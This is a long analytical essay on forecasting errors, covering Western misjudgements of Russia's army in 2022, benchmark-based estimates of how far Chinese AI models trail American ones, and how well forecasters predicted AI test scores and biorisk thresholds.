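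The first two rows made Russia look overwhelming. In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien, the historian Hew Strachan traces this way of thinking to *The Military Balance*, an annual count of every state's troops and weapons that analysts tend to start from. But Russia sent only part of its army, and the force it assembled was hardly larger than the army it had to defeat. Analysts knew its size and published it. Rough equality overall does not rule out a quick win, because an attacker can concentrate on one road, but it should have made people hesitate before predicting victory within hours.

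The count of Russian aircraft was accurate but still misled people. In January 2022 a commentary from RAND, an American research organisation, noted that 92% of Russian air force pilots had recent combat experience in Syria, but that Russian pilots had little experience of flying through hostile air defences. It still concluded that Russian strikes would probably overwhelm Ukraine's air defences. In the four-link chain from sign to result, analysts got the sign right but mostly took capacity and use for granted. A reader may similarly take an AI model's test results as a guide to what it does on live systems.

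Analysts also applied different standards to the two armies. They discussed Ukrainian corruption at length but seldom Russian military corruption, although Russian prosecutors had announced charges against 2,800 military officials in 2019. They treated Syria as good preparation for the Russian army to fight in Ukraine, although local forces did most of the ground fighting there, but gave the Ukrainians little credit for eight years of war in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, where Russia had made no significant advance since early 2015. Ukraine had meanwhile doubled its number of artillery battalions. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that examined a possible war from the Ukrainian side.

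All this explains the failure well in hindsight, but it doesn't show that analysts who had weighed supply and morale properly would have forecast correctly. To show that, Cohen and O'Brien would need cases in which someone rated such factors in advance and did better. Their closest example is a report that was one of the few to treat Russian corruption as a weakness and one of the few to doubt strongly that Russia would succeed. Rutland adds that neither man is a specialist on Russia, and that critics accuse them of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine.

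### The replies

Cohen and O'Brien had made much the same charge in articles in 2022, and two of the fullest replies came out before their study. In the first, *Strange Debacle*, the former Pentagon adviser Christopher Dougherty (2022) argues that analysts expected Russia to follow its own doctrine, and it mostly didn't. The invasion had no single commander. Officers pushed small units forward into ambushes without support, instead of using the battalion tactical groups that Western analysts had debated for years. Analysts knew that Russia was weak in supply and command. One of them, Dara Massicot, had named both as limits during a wargame several years earlier. Dougherty thinks the analysts' mistake was to assume that Russian leaders knew it too and would plan a smaller war.

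Russian leaders may well not have known the state of their own forces. Dougherty reports that when he and other analysts discussed the failure on a podcast, they brought up corruption and false reporting inside the Russian military. A commander who reads that a battalion is ready when half its vehicles don't run is no better informed than a foreign analyst with a copy of *The Military Balance*. He may be worse informed, because he has more reason to trust what he reads.

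The study answers part of this. Cohen and O'Brien find no evidence that the Russian general staff objected to attacking on so many fronts, and they argue that poor supply and exposed columns would have hurt a narrower invasion too. Analysts had also foreseen the plan in outline. One pre-war paper described five lines of advance and expected Russia to use all of them. Many analysts counted this as a Russian strength, because Ukraine could not defend everywhere at once, and some of their maps showed thrusts further than Russia attempted. Dougherty's defence therefore applies much better to the way Russia carried out the plan than to the plan itself. He is probably right that the army would have looked less foolish if it had started with the limited Donbas campaign it had turned to by June 2022.

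Dougherty also defends the Pentagon's habit of assuming a competent enemy. He says overestimating an opponent wastes resources, whereas underestimating one leads to catastrophe. This makes sense for a country preparing to fight that opponent itself. But in 2022 governments were also deciding whether to arm Ukraine, and for that decision overestimating Russia meant underestimating Ukraine's chances. Cohen and O'Brien believe that such pessimism held back Western weapons. It may have, but the reason officials gave lawmakers at Milley's briefings was that Russia could use large deliveries as an excuse to invade.

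Bettina Renz, a specialist on the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, thinks the critics blame the wrong people. In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), she attributes the overestimates of Russia's army to politicians, generals and commentators who had ignored Russia for years. In January 2014 a conference at NATO's defence college concluded that Russia was "neither a threat nor a partner". Russia seized Crimea within weeks, and the same groups soon credited Putin with genius and his army with a new kind of "hybrid" war. Specialists objected at the time, including the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll, who wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia was now the greater danger.

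Renz says that a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view" among experts, which contradicts Cohen and O'Brien. Neither side offers a count, and they are largely describing different writings. Most of Renz's examples are studies of Russian military reform from before 2020, which were often cautious. Most of the forecasts in the CSIS study date from the last few months before the invasion, when journalists and members of parliament were asking what would happen to Ukraine. The caution of the earlier studies doesn't excuse the later forecasts, some of which came from leading specialists.

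Her deeper objection is that better analysis might not have helped. Researchers can't do fieldwork on the Russian military, and morale changes with circumstances. Poor morale and leadership did not stop Russia from getting what it wanted in Crimea and Syria. Even a complete list of weaknesses doesn't show their combined effect in a particular war. Western scholars had documented most of the Soviet Union's flaws before 1991 without foreseeing its collapse.

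She is probably right, but then the forecasts should have been much less certain. Cohen and O'Brien make this point, and their argument is stronger. Analysts who believed that war was unpredictable would not have predicted that Kyiv would fall within hours. They could also have started from the record of past wars. Rutland cites a finding by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow that countries which started wars after 1945 lost 80% of them. That figure is little help in predicting the first week, since an attacker can take a capital quickly and still lose the war, as the United States did in Afghanistan.

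Some analysts argue that predictions of a quick Russian victory were nearly right, because a faster capture of Hostomel airfield might have let Russian columns rush into Kyiv. Cohen and O'Brien doubt that a column would have got far in a large city full of armed defenders. Nobody can settle that, but a day's delay there does not explain why Russia failed to control the air or why its army later retreated from around Kharkiv.

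### Did distance cause the error?

If distance was to blame, people closer to the two armies should have judged them better, but the Russian leadership did not. The CIA director, William Burns, told Congress that the American government believed Putin had counted on taking Kyiv within two days, according to CKPG Today's *Russia underestimated Ukraine's resistance, US official says*. That expectation was about as wrong as the American estimate, even though Putin commanded the Russian army. Renz argues that Russian intelligence officers shaped their reports to please him, and that the Kremlin expected hardly any resistance. Putin had no reliable view of his army's condition, and he was further from Ukrainian opinion than many foreigners were.

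The Ukrainian evidence is mixed. A New York Times headline in December 2021 read "Ukraine Commanders Say a Russian Invasion Would Overwhelm Them". Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former defence minister, said in February that Russia could seize any Ukrainian city but did not yet have the 200,000 troops for a full-scale invasion, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Russia has enough troops ready to take Kyiv* (2022). He was too pessimistic about the cities, but he noticed the shortage of troops that many foreign analysts overlooked. Other Ukrainian officers were confident, and one pre-war report concluded that any assessment of their forces made this attitude "difficult to understand". Public statements are also poor evidence of private belief, because commanders may have reason to exaggerate a threat if they want foreign weapons, or a government to play it down if it fears panic.

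Soldiers who had trained or advised the Ukrainian army since 2014 seem to have judged best. Cohen and O'Brien found some of the most optimistic commentators among them, though they give no numbers, and trainers may simply like the armies they train. Britain had such soldiers but made little use of them. According to Strachan, it treated their reports as records of military diplomacy, not as evidence of how well Ukraine could fight. Being close to the units that would do the fighting probably helped people judge, although access to the top of the Russian state did not.

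Some of what mattered may have been impossible for anyone to know in advance. Sentinel Colorado reports that weeks before the invasion, someone at a private intelligence briefing asked whether President Zelensky was a Churchill or an Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who had fled in August 2021. Zelensky himself may not have known the answer. The agencies had expected the Afghan army to hold out far longer than it did, and six months later they underestimated the Ukrainian army. According to KTVZ, they began reviewing how they judge a foreign army's will to fight, using both countries as case studies.

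### The counteroffensive of 2023

In June 2022 Dougherty warned that analysts might now underestimate Russia, because an army that lacked the supplies and command to seize Kyiv would need less of both to defend ground near its own border. Ukraine's successes that autumn around Kharkiv and Kherson made the warning look too gloomy. In June 2023 Ukraine attacked in the south with brigades that NATO countries had helped to train and equip. It hoped to reach the Sea of Azov, roughly 100 kilometres away, and cut the Russian forces in two.

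Western expectations of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive were divided. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that American, British and Ukrainian officers had wargamed it, and that the Americans thought Ukraine could, at best, reach the sea in 60 to 90 days. The intelligence agencies were less hopeful, and a leaked American assessment from February 2023 predicted only modest territorial gains. By November the Ukrainians had advanced about 17 kilometres. Their commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, told The Economist that, by NATO's textbooks and his own side's calculations, four months should have been enough to reach Crimea.

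The planners therefore underestimated Russia, although a best case is not a forecast, and the agencies that had failed in 2022 came closer this time. Overreaction to the earlier mistake may partly explain the planners' error. But the optimists overrated the attacking side in both years, so they may have repeated the same error rather than overcorrected. Zaluzhnyi's calculation is also evidence against distance as the explanation, since hardly anyone was closer to the Ukrainian army than he was.

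## How far China's AI models trail American ones

Foreign analysts can test much of Chinese AI because several Chinese companies publish their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Analysts had no such way to test the Russian army before it went to war. Most people give the result as a lag in months. If a new Chinese model performs about as well as the best American model of eight months ago, they say that China is eight months behind. This figure describes the past, although people often treat it as the time China would need to catch up.

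### Estimates from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 and 2024, when outsiders had few strong Chinese models to test, people tended to estimate China's lag in years. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that China was about two years behind. Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, put the American lead at two or three years that May. In December he told ABC News that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up in the previous six months. One of the Chinese programs he had in mind came from DeepSeek, a small company that grew out of a hedge fund.

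Later data suggest that both the estimate and the retraction were wrong. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. An estimate of two years was therefore at least 1.7 times the measured gap, and three years at least 2.6 times. Schmidt's claim that China had "caught up" was also wrong, if he meant it literally. He and Tsai may have been considering more than test scores, such as chips or money. Distance doesn't explain Tsai's error well, since his own company was building some of the best Chinese models.

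DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts. Opinion then moved towards overestimating China, much as it had with Soviet missiles after the first Sputnik. Even Lennart Heim, a careful specialist, overestimated China when he forecast in 2025, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, that it would probably match American models that year. At the end of the year, the newest models from DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot AI scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. OpenAI had released models that scored 145 and 147 in April, so China was still about eight months behind. The wrong forecast doesn't undermine Heim's main argument that matching a few models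 would matter less than America's roughly tenfold advantage in total computing power.

### DeepSeek's chips and training cost

Much of the alarm in January 2025 was about cost. People said that DeepSeek had trained its model for $6 million, when American companies were spending many times as much. The number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. The company counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips it used, and multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2 to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted in the report that this total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also left out the price of buying the chips, since it assumed that DeepSeek rented them.

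In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in Nature that the further training needed to turn V3 into R1 cost $294,000, on 512 H800s. The V3 and R1 runs together cost just under $6 million, so the popular figure was about right for the final training of R1. But investors seem to have taken it as the cost of becoming able to train R1, which was far higher.

Outsiders were meanwhile estimating how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that his understanding was about 50,000 H100s, which American export rules barred from China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also arrived at about 50,000, but thought most were weaker versions that Nvidia had made to comply with the rules, and put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. In March 2025 DeepSeek reported that it was serving its models to users on about 1,800 H800s on average,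 and in the Nature paper it acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older chip. Nobody can check the estimates yet, because DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how many chips it owned in total, and a company can train a model on 2,000 chips while owning 50,000.

DeepSeek was also rumoured to no longer need American chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) mention posts claiming that its next reasoning model had been trained on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but they found no confirmation. Of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in their data, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. They contrast this with a claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that China was "very, very close" behind in computing. Huang knew the chip market well, but he was also lobbying for permission to sell to China, and a strong Chinese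 rival helped his case.

### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested it within days. CAISI (2026) ran the model on chips it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by V4 Pro and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

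| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
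| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| All domains | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and that it performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own estimate was lower. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that the model fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", or about 40 to 75 percent of CAISI's figure. This is still a notable admission from a company with a product to promote. The estimate refers to standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 does best. DeepSeek acknowledged that V4 was slightly worse than the best closed models on tasks that take many steps and require tools.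 On an internal test of such work, V4 only approached Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

CAISI makes its disagreement with DeepSeek look larger than it is. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 trails American models by eight months. It contrasts this with DeepSeek's own data, by which it says V4 is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek's scores may support that reading, but DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months.

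DeepSeek and CAISI reached different estimates of V4 because they used different tests. V4 looked roughly level with American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but fell behind on several that the company left out. There is no sign that DeepSeek inflated its results. CAISI repeated one of the company's tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. A reader of DeepSeek's report would have overestimated the model even though the scores were accurate.

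### From test answers to a lag in months

CAISI calculated its overall scores with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Like Epoch AI's index, the method estimates capability and difficulty together, but it uses results on individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. The calculation has four steps.

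1. Each model has an unknown capability, θ, and each task has an unknown difficulty, δ.
2. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.
3. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, and gave each benchmark equal weight within its domain.
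4. CAISI converts θ to a more readable scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The formula in step 2 makes the odds equal to e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their capabilities. One number can therefore describe the gap between two models on both easy and hard tasks.

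GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points. Every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4's odds on any given task (3 to the power of 460/200). Where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 has odds of 12.5 to 1, or a 93% chance, so it does not solve 12.5 times as many tasks. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, and if the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16. The factor of 3 may also be rounded. In a joint report that July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the scale as one on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would make the ratio about 14 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

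To convert points into months, CAISI plots the scores of the best American models against their release dates and finds when they were at V4's level. The best American scores rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months after that, or nearly 60 a month, so an error of 28 points in V4's score changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks. Chance errors in the scores matter much less than the choice of tests.

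The simple version of the theory that CAISI used also assumes that capability is one quantity. V4's results don't fit that assumption very well, because the model almost equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solves less than half as many of the hacking puzzles. Earlier Chinese models had a similar profile. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, 93% to 92%, but solved 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, compared with 74% for GPT-5. The eight-month estimate is an average over skills in which the lag is probably close to zero and skills in which it may be much longer.

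### Why other measures give other answers

Epoch AI's estimate of seven months and CAISI's estimate of eight hardly conflict. Epoch's is an average over several years, while CAISI's is for one model in one month, and eight months is well within Epoch's range of four to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also treats V4 as consistent with a lead of about seven months, and adds that the gap may be widening.

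AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese with American ones, and tested only cyber skills. Its estimate looks different from CAISI's mostly because it includes a second Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow cyber tests GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. V4 Pro scored between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which puts it five to eight months behind, close to CAISI's result. Clark adds that the gap was somewhat longer on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on these tests.

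Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, estimated a gap that sounds far smaller. Its analyst Robert Lea wrote on 5 October that the best Chinese models trailed by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, and Anthropic's best model had scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the higher score.

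A percentage of this kind shrinks as both models approach full marks, even if one stays just as far ahead of the other. The next table shows this for two invented models. The stronger model's odds of success are always 12.5 times the weaker model's.

| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap as a share of the stronger score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 58% | 83% |
| 50% | 93% | 46% |
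| 90% | 99.1% | 9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1% |

In CAISI's own results, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the OTIS-AIME mathematics benchmark and V4 scored 97%, a gap of 3%, although their overall scores were 460 points apart. A fall in the gap from 15% to 3% could therefore come partly from both sides mastering the test rather than from a shorter lag.

The ceiling doesn't fully explain how close the LiveBench scores were, though. A score of 83.4 leaves some room at the top, and DeepSeek's model was still close to Anthropic's when the scores are converted to odds, at 4.3 to Anthropic's 5.0, a ratio of only 1.17. V4.1 Flash was also newer than the model CAISI had measured. Still, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and a single benchmark can't show that the gap had closed elsewhere.

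Odds calculated from whole-benchmark scores also understate the difference between two models. In CAISI's results, no benchmark on which both models fell short of 100% has a ratio close to 12.5. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, GPT-5.5's 79% and V4's 46% give a ratio of 4.4. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, which V4 solves 10% and 90% of the time. GPT-5.5, with 12.5 times the odds on each, would solve them 58% and 99% of the time. The models' average scores would be 50% and 79%, which give a ratio of less than four. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is therefore enough to lower the ratio. A poor fit between the theory and the data could also lower it, and CAISI has not yet published the full account of its method that it promised.

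### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI's critics can point out that nobody else can check some of its tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation, an outside non-profit, wrote ARC-AGI-2, but the question set CAISI used is not public either. The cyber benchmark is CAISI's own selection of 285 puzzles from a university's training site. V4 loses to Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on these three tests, which account for half of the nine benchmarks under CAISI's weighting. It beats Opus 4.6 on four of the other six. Without the three tests, DeepSeek's claim to be about level with Opus 4.6 would look fair.

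CAISI uses private tests because developers can't have trained on the answers, whereas a public benchmark's questions, and often its answers, may end up in a model's training data. It also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4's results, so it can't have picked tests because V4 failed them. The set could still favor American models in general, and CAISI had some idea of DeepSeek's weaknesses from testing its earlier models. On balance I expect the private tests to be the better guide to unfamiliar work, but they don't show why V4 did worse on them. V4 may have been trained on too many of the public questions, or it may just be worse at hacking and long programming jobs.

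V4's one cyber score is also partly an inference. V4 attempted only some of the 285 puzzles, and CAISI imputed the score of 32% from that subset. This is reasonable under item response theory. V4's results on the puzzles it attempted give an estimate of its capability, other models' results give the difficulty of the rest, and the formula predicts how many of those V4 would have solved. But the prediction relies on the same theory as the final score, and this benchmark makes up the whole cyber domain. CAISI marks the score as imputed but doesn't say how many puzzles V4 attempted. The best reassurance is that AISI, using different tests, placed V4 at a similar level in cyber.

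Then there is the matter of a government judging a foreign rival. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". President Trump's AI plan had ordered the evaluation. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts its chart, on which the gap widens, with one from the ranking firm Artificial Analysis, on which it holds fairly steady. (The two charts use different scales. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a bigger gap in points.)

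Despite the political interest, CAISI has published results that favor DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. V4's weights are public, so anyone who suspects CAISI of fixing the scores can rerun the public tests. Bias could more easily enter through the choice of tests and the wording of summaries. For example, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in cyber, although its success rate was 51% on one of the two cyber benchmarks, compared with 37% for V3.1, and no higher than V3.1's on the other.

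### Kimi K3 and the figures for late 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Its main evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare two models' work and vote for the one they prefer. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is mostly building web pages, and it cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8.

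Within a week the British and American institutes had published a test of K3's cyber skills. They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It also finished well behind them in a simulated attack on a company network.

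The test was narrow. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, and because of how the model was hosted, the institutes ran only a few evaluations and estimated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary users can't do. The institutes' results are consistent with the Arena votes, because a model can be good at building attractive web pages and poor at breaking into browsers. Axios was wrong to treat a win at building web pages as the end of the American lead in general.

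DeepSeek made a similar claim for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports a score of 74.2% on the programming benchmark Deep-SWE, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran the comparison itself, and a lead of 0.2 points is too small to mean much. After V4, it would be sensible to wait for results on tests DeepSeek did not choose.

By late November the gap looked wide again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a gap of 28%. Less than eight weeks earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had reported a gap of 3%. The change overstates how much further China fell behind in that time, because Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, had just added some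 on which Chinese models did worse. American companies had also released stronger models in the meantime.

The estimates in months changed much less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI finding that GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware also projects that the lag could reach nine months, assuming that American companies get better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. The article also describes tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Both measures may well slow China down. But forecasters who predict the quality of China's models from its chip supply have a poor record, and in late November no published test showed a lag of nine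 months.

### Measured lag and perceived threat

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks these measurements have little influence on what Americans believe. People kept saying China was catching up or winning, even though tests repeatedly showed it months behind. She was writing after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allowed. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

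Qian thinks this happens because people judge the threat by China's other advantages, which they misjudge. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips, which extra power can't replace. Well-known researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. In terms of the four-link chain, people see a sign, such as power stations, and assume the result without checking the links in between.

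She is persuasive about the signs. Her claim that anxiety makes people believe them has weaker support, largely conversations and the persistence of the belief. A person can also accept the measured lag and still worry about it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counted. His estimate matches the test results. He and Qian disagree about how much harm a rival could do with a six-month-old model, which benchmarks of model capability don't measure.

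## Forecasts of AI test scores

People who forecast next year's AI test scores can't download and test the models, as analysts could with DeepSeek's, because the models don't exist yet. But each forecast is a number or a probability, so it is easy to check when somebody runs the test a year or two later.

Many of the forecasts that people have checked come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. On the whole, its forecasters underestimated AI models. A separate survey of AI enthusiasts was more accurate, at least on test scores.

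### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

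Four of these were about AI tests. MATH is a set of mathematics contest problems, MMLU a large set of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY a set of questions about long texts. The fourth question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

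| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, this presumably means the probability of a score at least that high. For an unbiased forecaster, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average about 50%. If the four results were independent, an unbiased forecaster would get an average as low as the superforecasters' about once in 1,000 tries, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. (The chance that four numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 add up to s or less is s⁴/24 when s is at most 1. The sums are 0.389 for the superforecasters and 0.985 for the experts.) The results weren't independent, because better language models raised all four scores, so the true odds are less extreme. The experts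 may just have been unlucky, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' result.

The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

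### The virology test

The institute's biosecurity survey produced a larger error, of more than five years. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to find and fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's memo of the same title.

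Part of that error may have come from misjudging the virologists. Williams and her colleagues compared the models with five human teams only after the survey, once they had seen how important the threshold was to the panel. Respondents therefore had to guess how well the virologists would do as well as how good the models would become. They may well have overestimated the virologists, because the test is hard even for specialists. Experts got only 21.1% right on the questions that need no images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer AI model.

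The panel also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team. Although o3 has met that condition, this doesn't confirm the panel's belief that meeting it would multiply the risk by five. The experts had expected to wait more than five years for such a model, so they may have pictured something far more capable than o3 when they gave the higher estimate.

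The risk estimate probably can't be checked soon. If the yearly risk stayed the same, it would take about 190 years without such an epidemic to make 0.3% ten times as well supported as 1.5%. The panel's estimate of how much safeguards would help is also untested. The panel judged that the risk would be 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring it back down to 0.4%.

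### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 participants were early in their careers, and half of the group thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI later compared the participants' median forecasts with the results.

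| Measure | Latest value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
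| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Errors of a few points mean little, because the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and OSWorld's developers altered most of its tasks in July 2025. The Cybench error is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

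Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did so on the five benchmarks, so their width was about right, but only 58% did on revenue.

The revenue forecast was little more than half the true figure, partly because it started from an outdated number. The survey's organisers gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had applied the same growth factor of 3.4 to that total, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion. This would still have been 28% too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

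Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath but too low on revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. She points out that this is the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

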